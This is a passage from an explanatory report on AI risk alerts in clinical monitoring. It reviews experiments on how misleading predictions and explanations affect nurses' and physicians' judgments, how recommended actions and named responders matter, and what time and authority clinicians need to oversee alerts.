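- AI annotations that highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations.

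Participants were judged on whether they were more concerned about the patients who had emergencies than about the others. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured performance as the gap between participants' average concern for emergency patients and their average concern for the others. If that gap is 4 points without AI, a 60% improvement widens it to 6.4 points. A 100% loss closes it, so participants no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% loss leaves a gap of −0.8 points, meaning that participants are on average more worried about the patients who are safe.

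Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change these results. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, so highlighted data may mislead a nurse even without a score. According to the university, performance collapsed when a prediction was wrong, even if the explanatory data shown with the prediction did not support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said the effect of the annotations was "roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator". The annotations might have had more influence if the score had been less conspicuous, but the experiment did not vary how the score looked.

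The participants had the skill to catch these errors. Without AI, nurses easily judged some cases that the algorithm struggled with, so the two together should have covered each other's weaknesses. But when a misleading prediction accompanied one of these cases, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell which predictions were right. Morey and his colleagues think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They do not attribute the errors to a lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the judgment to the AI.

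This is strong evidence that a wrong score can override good judgment, but the figures describe the best and worst predictions, not typical ones. If every prediction were as good as the best or as bad as the worst, the AI would still help on average as long as roughly two in three were good. A hospital that looked only at the average could easily miss the harm from bad predictions, so the researchers also propose rules for testing clinicians and AI together.

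The experiment also did not test an explanation like SHAP, because its annotations highlighted relevant data without showing why the algorithm gave its percentage. A separate Ohio State University summary, *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), is slightly more cautious, concluding that explanations did not consistently offset the harm from poor predictions.

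### Explanations that openly showed a bad reason

In a 2023 trial in the medical journal *JAMA*, researchers deliberately built models that made predictions for bad reasons, which gave explanations a better chance to expose errors. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

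Participants first judged two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six with AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. About half of the participants also saw an explanation, an image that marked the parts of the X-ray the model based its prediction on.

| Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
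|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). At the upper limit, explanations would have undone nearly two thirds of the harm. The trial therefore does not rule out a worthwhile benefit, but explanations are very unlikely to have undone all of the harm.

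University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians should be able to recognise this mistake, just as they should recognise that the prediction that asthma lowers risk is wrong. Yet even with the explanations, they did not regain most of the accuracy they had lost.

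One possible reason is that a highlighted patch of bone is hard to interpret. It shows which area the model used, but not that the model was treating thin bone as evidence for a diagnosis. A clinician could easily assume that the highlighting was slightly inaccurate and carry on. The research team wants tools that explain a model's reasons in terms clinicians can understand.

### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

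Written explanations are easier to understand, which may also make them more persuasive. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested them in two experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the experiments in August 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were melanoma or harmless moles, once with an AI suggestion and once without. For every participant, the AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

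| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

These results follow the same pattern as the example of the 100 ratings. People who read written explanations improved the most overall, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for those who saw only the diagnosis, but they were also misled the most. Compared with the diagnosis alone, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. On these figures, they would reduce accuracy overall if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. The extra loss from wrong advice with a written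 explanation was statistically significant, but the overall differences between explanation types were not.

In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but non-cancerous mole for melanoma, and the language model justified the diagnosis partly by stating that one half of the mole did not match the other. The description was fair, but someone without training would not know that irregular moles can be harmless. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely cited features that were absent, and more often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

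*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT, reports that people without medical training found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was most noticeable for those the dermatologists had rated low.

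In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience had a much harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall. The gain was 25.8 points for physicians who saw only the AI's diagnosis and 17.7 points for those who also read a written explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, its advice barely changed physicians' accuracy, whichever type of explanation they saw.

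Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise protected them, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not have fallen by 21 points. A physician who would have been wrong anyway and who copied the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy. Counting how often physicians' final answers matched the AI's wrong ones would be more informative.

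The same problem affects a second measure in the study. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Each physician saw only two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. With an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, a physician who ignored the AI would get two such cases wrong about 78% of the time, and could then be classed as deferential. Deferential physicians were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues suggest this may reflect weaker critical thinking, but the definition alone would produce some of the difference.

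The physicians also seem to have resisted a lot of good advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time and their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, while the AI was right in about 79% of cases. They may have had sensible reasons for caution, such as not knowing how accurate the AI was. But people who are slow to accept any advice will avoid many of the AI's errors without being able to identify them.

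A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence for an effect of expertise. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and a larger share of them were deferential. Their lower unaided ability could again explain part of the gap.

One clear benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This closer match held when the AI was wrong, whereas the other types of explanation weakened the match. For lay people, written explanations of wrong advice made confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Confidence matters in triage because a nurse who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague before closing an alert.

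Some participants saw the AI's suggestion before giving any answer. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Among physicians with written explanations, however, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first, as it usually does in remote monitoring.

### Doctors who rejected unsafe doses

Clinicians can be very good at rejecting wrong advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the simulated ward study in which some doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. The 38 intensive care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. They examined a mannequin, read the chart and chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor. Then they saw an AI's suggested doses with four kinds of explanation, and could change their own doses.

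Two of the six suggestions were unsafe. One was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Physicians said they would stop a machine from carrying out 83% of the unsafe suggestions and 29% of the safe ones.

The separation here is much better than in the example of the 100 ratings. The 29% also matters less than it might seem, because a doctor who stops a safe dose may prescribe another that is just as good.

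The paper's abstract reports a higher share of clinicians, 92%, rejecting unsafe advice. This includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the dose. Festor and colleagues reasonably expect that such requests would usually lead to a rejection. But physicians asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 36% after seeing safe advice, so some requests had little to do with noticing an error.

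The explanations probably did little to help physicians reject unsafe advice. Every physician saw them, so there is no comparison group. In eye-tracking data from Nagendran and colleagues, physicians did not clearly look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but those who rated a particular type more highly did not look at it more. Physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice, which they might have done if they were investigating what had gone wrong.

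The simplest interpretation is that the physicians compared the AI's dose with the dose they had just chosen and saw that it was far off. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, whereas a 1.3 kg error on a bathroom scale is much harder to notice. The physicians also had no other patients waiting.

The simulation also tested whether a colleague could change physicians' minds. For one of the two unsafe suggestions, a researcher playing the bedside nurse had three scripted attempts to persuade the physician. Only two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. Once people have reached a confident judgment, both colleagues and on-screen explanations seem unlikely to change it.

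### The best evidence in favour of explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for written reasoning. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 patient cases with scans. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups saw advice from the language model GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw step-by-step reasoning towards a diagnosis, and the third saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

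In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their data on how often radiologists followed the advice do not really support this.

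| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnosis only | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Radiologists followed it when it was right | 81% to 90% | 91% to 94% | 75% to 88% |
| Radiologists followed it when it was wrong | 25% to 31% | 30% | 63% to 80% |

The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only one diagnosis, but they caught many more errors than those who saw a list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages physicians from considering other diagnoses.

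Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems to have helped radiologists in two other ways. They followed right diagnoses slightly more often, and the model was right more often when asked to reason in steps, so they had better advice to follow. The benefit remained when a statistical analysis accounted for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases that the model got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though this removed many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

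All the figures for wrong advice come from very few cases. With step-by-step reasoning, the model was wrong about four of the 20 cases, and these were not all the same cases it got wrong in the other formats. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect, in either direction, on how often clinicians catch errors.

Another approach uses explanations to send clinicians back to the evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and physicians to judge whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was right on 18 X-rays and wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card that listed which part of the X-ray to check and what signs to look for. The card did not include the AI's conclusion or any argument for it.

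When the AI was wrong, participants with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. An exploratory analysis also suggested that they were less likely to accept wrong advice without checking it. The case for explanations depends on this kind of checking. But this experiment mainly measured where people looked, and looking longer at an X-ray doesn't necessarily lead to the right answer.

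The card is also more like a short checklist than an explanation of the AI's reasoning. A weight alert could include a similar prompt, such as "ask whether the patient has changed scales", even if the alert came with no explanation of the AI's score.

### Expertise, explanation quality or the task

Expertise may explain why intensive care doctors rejected most of the wrong advice they saw, while hospital clinicians and nursing students often accepted it. Tajima cites a study by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, while wrong advice reduced accuracy. People with more work experience were less susceptible to wrong advice. The difference between physicians and medical students in skin diagnosis is also consistent with this explanation.

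But expertise has not reliably protected clinicians from wrong AI advice. The *JAMA* participants were qualified and were judging common hospital problems, yet biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. Radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues averaged nearly 14 years' experience, and most of them followed wrong advice when it came as a list. In the sepsis simulation, junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe doses, compared with 83% for senior doctors, and asked for a second opinion far more often. Morey, Rayo and Woods write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Their experiment is weak evidence on this point, since only 12 of its 462 participants were licensed nurses.

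How accurate and informative an explanation is seems to matter less than one would hope. In the skin study, physicians' results were much the same whether dermatologists had rated the explanations as good or poor. Spitzer and colleagues likewise found that the correctness of an explanation had only a limited effect on whether radiologists followed the advice. It may matter more whether an explanation prompts the clinician to check the evidence. The evidence card prompted people to look at the X-ray again, and the melanoma system that modestly improved dermatologists' accuracy outlined features they could check on the image. A fluent paragraph supporting a diagnosis gives clinicians less reason to re-examine the image.

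The task probably explains more of the difference than expertise or explanation quality does. The doctors in the sepsis simulation faced extreme errors, had unlimited time and committed to a dose before seeing the AI's. The nursing students had the data they needed, and without AI they could judge many of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, but they saw the red bar while they were still deciding. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also differed in the participants' training, the kind of advice and how the researchers defined an error. No experiment described here varied expertise, explanation quality and task independently.

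Like the nursing students, a monitoring nurse usually sees the score before she has formed an opinion, but she can phone the patient. If the explanation points to the weight gain, she may ask about it, learn of the new scale and reject the false alert, provided she treats the explanation as something to check and not as a reason to believe the score.

Now suppose the new scale reads 1.3 kg too light and the woman really has gained 1.3 kg of fluid. Her weight appears steady, her score is 18%, and the service raises no alert. If the nurse looks at the explanation anyway, it correctly shows that weight added nothing to the score. This is falsely reassuring about the patient, and the nurse has no obvious reason to call her.

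## Giving reasons compared with recommending an action

An explanation can be faithful, clear and persuasive and still leave a nurse unsure what to do. A nurse who sees that weight gain accounts for 18 of the 40 points in a patient's risk score has to choose between calling the patient, changing a dose and sending an ambulance. Actionability is the degree to which a clinician can tell from an output what to do next. It is relevant to the fifth premise in the argument for explanations, that a changed judgment leads to better action for the patient.

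In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) define actionability more loosely, as the ability to support practical action. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about mock AI recommendations and catalogued 60 actions that relied on 12 kinds of information. Some are physical actions, such as ringing a pharmacist, but others are changes of mind. Asked what they would do after learning which variables a model used, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more." Under this definition, an explanation that only raises trust counts as actionable. The narrower meaning is more useful here because clinicians often follow wrong advice, which makes raising trust a poor goal for an alert.

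### Three messages about one weight gain

The 70-year-old woman with heart failure has gained 1.3 kg overnight, and the model estimates her risk at 40%. Her alert could include any or all of these messages.

| Message | What the nurse might see |
|---|---|
| Why the risk is high | Weight up 1.3 kg since yesterday (+18 points), oxygen 93% (+9 points) |
| What to do | Phone her this morning and ask about breathlessness, swelling, salty food and missed tablets |
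| Who will do it | The duty nurse phones by noon. If the patient doesn't answer, the heart failure doctor takes over |

The model can give reasons based on the patient's readings, but it needs more information to recommend an action. Someone has to set the threshold for phoning the patient by weighing the risk of missing a problem against the risk of making an unnecessary call. Only the service can provide information about who is on duty and who is authorized to change a dose.

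A SHAP chart therefore explains the model's 40% estimate but doesn't by itself justify phoning the patient, because that decision also depends on the threshold. Counterfactuals can seem to recommend an action only because some doctors misread them as treatment advice.

### The case for a clear next step

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue most directly for recommending an action in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the protocol for VITAL-MD, a trial in four South Korean hospitals. This team, which is not the one that tested Sentinel, argues that mathematical explanations such as SHAP fail to produce clinical action and that clinicians in acute care often find them unhelpful. They want to give staff practical guidance on how to respond to an alert instead.

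The trial's software, DeepCARS, uses four vital signs to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. Over a year that ended in March 2026, the hospitals switched from conventional warning scores to DeepCARS one after another, in random order. The researchers will count cardiac arrests and measure how soon staff took steps such as consulting a critical care doctor, stepping up antibiotics or moving the patient to intensive care. They expect the first results in 2027.

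VITAL-MD won't test the argument in its own protocol, because no group of clinicians sees DeepCARS with SHAP explanations or with a recommended treatment. DeepCARS produces a score from 0 to 100. When the score crosses a threshold, a rapid response team reviews the patient and the protocol advises staff to reassess care but doesn't require any specific action. If cardiac arrests fall, the trial will have shown that a score can protect patients without a detailed explanation, which would still be an important result. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS and would benefit if hospitals stopped asking for explanations.

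Some indirect evidence supports the argument. The VITAL-MD protocol cites CoMET, a randomised trial in which passively displaying AI-estimated risk did not improve patients' outcomes. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, found that they valued predictions when the alert came with specific interventions. But it also found that some distrusted such systems, partly because they lacked transparency, so clinicians seem to want both reasons and recommendations.

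Predicting sepsis may change little about how clinicians manage a patient. In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) surveyed hospital staff about individual sepsis alerts soon after they fired. Thirty per cent of nurses and 9% of other providers, such as physicians, said the alert had changed the patient's management. Six hours after the alert, 42% of nurses and 16% of other providers found it helpful.

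*Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract on the same survey, reports that an alert multiplied the odds of severe sepsis by 13 in earlier validation, so poor accuracy is not an obvious explanation. But if 2% of patients had severe sepsis, only about one alert in five would be for a patient who had it.

Leaving the plan alone is the right response to a false alert, or to a patient the team is already treating, which limits how far supporters of actionability can cite the survey as an example of what happens when a prediction arrives without a next step. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that highly trained clinicians frequently complain that predictive tools flag patients they already know about. A recommendation to give antibiotics adds nothing if the patient is already taking them. The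 survey also relied on what staff said they had changed, and its percentages don't show whether those changes were good.

### What a bare recommendation hides

The main objection to dropping the reasons is that a recommendation is harder to challenge without them. Suppose the woman's alert contains only "raise her diuretic dose". If her new scale reads 1.3 kg too high, following the advice could dehydrate her, and nothing on the screen would lead the nurse to ask about the scale.

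Some mistakes are visible only to someone who knows both the risk score and the threshold for acting on it. Suppose a man has a 25% risk and isn't answering his phone. The software recommends an ambulance because the service sends one at 20%. But he is near the end of life and wants to stay at home, so a needless admission would be half as bad for him as failing to send a needed ambulance, and his threshold should be one in three. The recommendation is therefore wrong for him, even though the score is right. A nurse who knows what he wants can work this out from the score and the threshold, but not from a chart of the readings behind the score.

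A nurse can also reject an unexplained recommendation if it conflicts with her own plan, as the doctors in the sepsis simulation probably did. But a slightly higher diuretic dose sounds too ordinary to conflict with her plan.

### One recommendation, several options or a warning

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how well physicians cope with recommendations that are often poor. They recruited 228 American critical care physicians and wrote six hard sepsis cases from real patients' records. In each case, the physician chose among 14 to 16 options for managing fluids and vasopressors over the next four hours. Each physician judged four to six cases, with AI advice on all but one.

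The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The AI ranked treatments by how often similar past patients had died after receiving them. A panel of five sepsis experts, who did not see the AI's output, had rated every treatment for every case. A choice counted as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating for that case. Each case had between one and four optimal treatments.

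The AI was weak on cases like these. Sivaraman and colleagues compared its choices with what clinicians had done for 6,928 past patients and found that its choices were associated with better outcomes overall. That advantage disappeared among the patients for whom a doctor would most want advice, which were those with abnormal results in many organ systems and those for whom very different treatments were plausible.

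| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving them more room to think, but the results were the opposite.

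No format differed significantly from working without AI. The single recommendation came closest, with an odds ratio of 1.69 and a p-value of 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons. It is therefore unclear whether a recommendation helps, though a gain of nine percentage points would matter to patients if it were real. The originally planned analysis, which used the panel's full seven-point ratings, gave weaker results: the recommendation's advantage over the options-to-avoid format was only just significant (p = 0.049), and its odds ratio compared with no AI was 1.22.

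The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% shows that physicians did not follow the AI blindly, but it does not measure how much the advice helped. A physician who ignored the AI completely would be expected to choose optimally about 47.1% of the time, so the advice accounts for at most the 9.2 percentage points between that figure and 56.3%.

The experiment also did not compare recommendations with reasons. All three formats named treatments, and the single recommendation came with only a brief note that the AI had based it on deaths among 100 similar patients. Of the 158 physicians who wrote comments, 23 wanted a causal explanation of the advice, and they were spread almost evenly across the three groups. Ten wanted to know which clinical features the AI used, and seven of these had seen the single recommendation, so some physicians wanted reasons even with the format that had the best results. Another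 23, all of whom had seen options to avoid, would have preferred to know what to do.

### How physicians improved poor advice

Sivaraman and colleagues examined how physicians did better than the AI's recommendation by placing the treatments on a grid, with fluid decisions along one axis and vasopressor decisions along the other. They sorted each choice into one of three groups: the treatment the AI recommended, an adjacent treatment (the same on one axis and one step away on the other) or any other treatment.

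Without AI, physicians chose the treatment it would have recommended 8.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% when they saw the recommendation. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so physicians who accepted the advice outright were not clearly distinguishing between the two.

The difference was in how often physicians chose an adjacent treatment. That share fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The increase was not statistically significant by itself, but the contrast between good and poor advice was. Physicians appear to have partly followed poor recommendations. They tended to accept the AI's fluid decision but change the vasopressor.

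One case was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure who had already received a litre of fluid. The share of physicians who chose a conditional plan, in which her response to fluid would determine whether she received a vasopressor, was 24 percentage points higher among those who saw the single recommendation than among those without AI. The AI could not have recommended this because its list of treatments contained no conditional plans.

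Adaptation worked well here partly because, when the AI recommended a poor treatment, adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than those further away. If the AI had been wrong by three steps instead of one, moving towards its advice could have made decisions worse. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it divides only six cases into good and poor advice, so it suggests a mechanism but does not establish one.

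Physicians' comments fit the idea that disagreement made them think again. Seven wrote that the AI made them think harder about the case or re-evaluate it, and five of the seven had seen the single recommendation. One reported feeling "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Some physicians who saw several options were frustrated that the AI suggested opposing treatments with similar confidence. The researchers suspect that a simple recommendation lets physicians focus more on the patient.

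In an earlier study by the same group, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while treating sepsis patients with an AI's help. Some ignored the AI throughout, some relied on it in every decision, and some considered each recommendation before accepting or overriding it as a whole. Others negotiated, following one part of a recommendation while adjusting or delaying another. Explanations made clinicians more confident but did not appear to change how often they agreed with the AI.

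*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* proposed judging each piece of AI information by how it advances a clinician's thinking, as well as by whether the clinician accepts the advice. The researchers observed six intensive care teams. With 25 physicians, they also tested eight kinds of information, including unusual features of a case, what colleagues had done for similar patients, and recommended plans. Physicians valued information that fitted the decision they were facing and added to what they already knew. By that test, a nurse gains little from being told "weight up 1.3 kg" when she can already see the weight chart, or from being told to phone the patient when she is already doing so.

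### Sending the alert to people who can act

The third message, who will act, may matter as much as the other two. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used a commercial score called the Epic Deterioration Index to automatically call rapid response teams, which bring critical care staff to a ward patient's bedside. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the patient's record (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). When a patient's score passes 60, it notifies the team by phone. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee at the group's main hospital chose to alert the rapid response team rather than the bedside nurse or the attending doctor.

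Thomas Nahass and colleagues compared outcomes before and after the change among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals (Rutgers Health, *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*). They published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

| Among high-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a rapid response team call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

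After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

This design cannot show that the notifications saved lives, because other things may have changed between the two periods, including staffing, treatment and the kind of patient who reached a score of 60. The unadjusted figures show a 24% drop in the odds of death, so differences in patients' measured risk seem to explain part of the fall, and unmeasured differences could explain more. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) calls the result an association, which is more accurate than Pennic's claim that the study proved the notifications drove the reduction.

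The size of the effect is another reason for caution. An 18% drop in the odds would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 stays. The team was called during 12.2 more stays per 100. If those extra calls produced the whole benefit, more than one in four would have had to prevent a death, which seems high. Earlier calls for patients whom the team would have seen anyway may have contributed. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications, and one senior author attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm."

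A stronger design compares patients who score just above the alert threshold with those just below it, since the two groups should be almost equally ill but only the first sets off an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this design to study the same score at one academic hospital, where nurses and physicians had a set procedure to follow together after an alert. Its main outcome was escalation of care, which included calls to the rapid response team. These calls were among the events the alert was meant to prevent, whereas increasing them was part of the plan at RWJBarnabas.

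A randomised trial tested a different warning system, CONCERN, which uses nurses' notes and records. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units that used the system, compared with 0.95% in the others. The trial can show that a warning system reduced deaths, but it did not vary the content of the alerts, so it does not show how that content affected deaths.

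*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that clinicians chose rapid response nurses to receive alerts from Sepsis Watch, an AI system in an emergency department, because they judged that frontline staff with alert fatigue might be the wrong recipients. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, an interview study of the same system, found that staff saw value in having a person pass the alert on.

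In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, emergency department nurses received the sepsis alerts and decided whether to tell a physician. They passed on about 55% of the alerts. Patients whose alerts they passed on were more likely to get antibiotics in time. But the nurses probably passed on the clearest cases, which physicians might have treated quickly anyway.

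### What carries over to a nurse with a phone

Monitoring nurses are more like those emergency department nurses than like a rapid response team. They can close an alert or pass it to a doctor, but the doctor cannot walk over to the bed because the patient is at home. An automatic notification would reach the nurses quickly, but it would not bring anyone who can examine the patient or give intravenous diuretics.

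The hospital mortality figures do not apply to home monitoring. Before the change, nearly one in four high-risk patients at RWJBarnabas died, whereas fewer than 1% of daily transmissions in the German heart failure data came in the week before an admission. Sending a team to every patient with a high score would therefore waste far more visits at home than on a ward. Recalculating a score every 15 minutes also achieves little when the patient is weighed only once a day.

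Naming a responder carries over to home monitoring, where it may matter more because nobody is nearby to notice an unanswered alert. The message has to cover what to do if the patient doesn't answer the phone and name someone who is on duty.

A nurse may be able to improve poor advice as the physicians did, depending on what her service allows. More than 90% of those physicians had at least five years' experience in intensive care, and they could choose any treatment on the grid. A nurse at Henri Mondor can adjust diuretics by a set algorithm, so she has some room to adapt a recommendation. A nurse who is only allowed to phone and report has much less room, though she can still tell the doctor that the advice looks wrong.

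The nurse has one advantage over the physicians in the experiment, who worked from written cases and could not ask the patients anything. Twenty-two of the physicians commented on the importance of further details, such as a bedside assessment. The nurse cannot listen to the woman's lungs, but she can ask the woman whether her ankles are swollen and whether she can lie flat.

The more harm an action could do, the more the nurse needs to see the reasons for recommending it. A mistaken recommendation to phone a patient usually wastes a few minutes, and the call itself may reveal the mistake. But if the mistake is to recommend raising a patient's diuretic dose, she may take the extra drug for days before anyone notices.

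Even a recommendation to call the patient is more useful with a reason. A nurse told only to call might ask the woman how she feels, hear that she is fine and close the alert without asking about the scale. No experiment described here has compared nurses given the reasons for an alert, nurses given the recommended action and nurses given both, so the advantage of combining them remains a reasonable guess.

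## What clinicians need in order to oversee AI alerts

Services that add AI to their monitoring usually promise that a clinician makes the final decision. This protects patients only if the clinician can oversee the AI, which means noticing a wrong output and stopping or changing what follows from it. To notice a wrong output, a nurse needs time, information that is independent of the AI, and the skill to judge the patient. To stop or change what follows, she needs the authority to override the AI. A nurse who lacks any of these can still open every alert and click "reviewed", so the records can show complete oversight even when the AI's errors went uncorrected.

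### Time for each alert

Suppose a proper review takes six minutes on average, which covers opening the record, looking at recent readings, reading the latest notes and phoning some of the patients. The nurse with 70 alerts on her list then needs

70 × 6 = 420 minutes, or seven hours.

That is nearly a whole shift, not counting breaks or follow-up calls. At the larger Dutch hospital, 700 alerts would take 70 hours, or ten nurses working seven hours each.

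A clinician with 70 alerts to review can finish sooner by looking at each one less carefully. Clinicians who graded readings in the Sentinel study took a median of 7 to 28 seconds per reading, though they didn't have to phone anyone. At that pace, she would finish in 8 to 33 minutes. The service's log would list 70 alerts and 70 reviews, the same as if she had spent seven hours on them.

The order of the list also matters. At six minutes per patient, she reaches only ten in the first hour. If the list is in random order, a patient who needs contact within an hour has a one in seven chance of getting it.

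Hospitals can require staff to review alerts without giving them time to do it. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente responded that its tools support clinicians and that care teams make the decisions. Half would be a low share compared with the list of 70, where five in six alerts are false, but even a fairly accurate system can overload nurses if the hospital hasn't set aside time for checking its alerts.

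### Which alerts a person reviews

AI can shorten the nurse's list by sorting the alerts first. Suppose it escalates 20 of the 70 alerts to her and dismisses the other 50. Of the 11 patients who need help, it escalates 10 and dismisses one.

| What the nurse reviews | Time per day | What happens to the wrongly dismissed patient |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 7 hours | The nurse sees the alert that day |
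| Only the 20 alerts the AI escalates | 2 hours | Nobody sees the alert |
| The 20 escalated alerts and a random 5 of the 50 dismissed | 2.5 hours | The nurse sees the alert about one time in ten |

Clinicians can find patients the AI wrongly dismissed only by reviewing every alert or auditing a sample of dismissals. A service that reviews only escalations will find needless escalations but no wrong dismissals, so its records may make the AI look too cautious.

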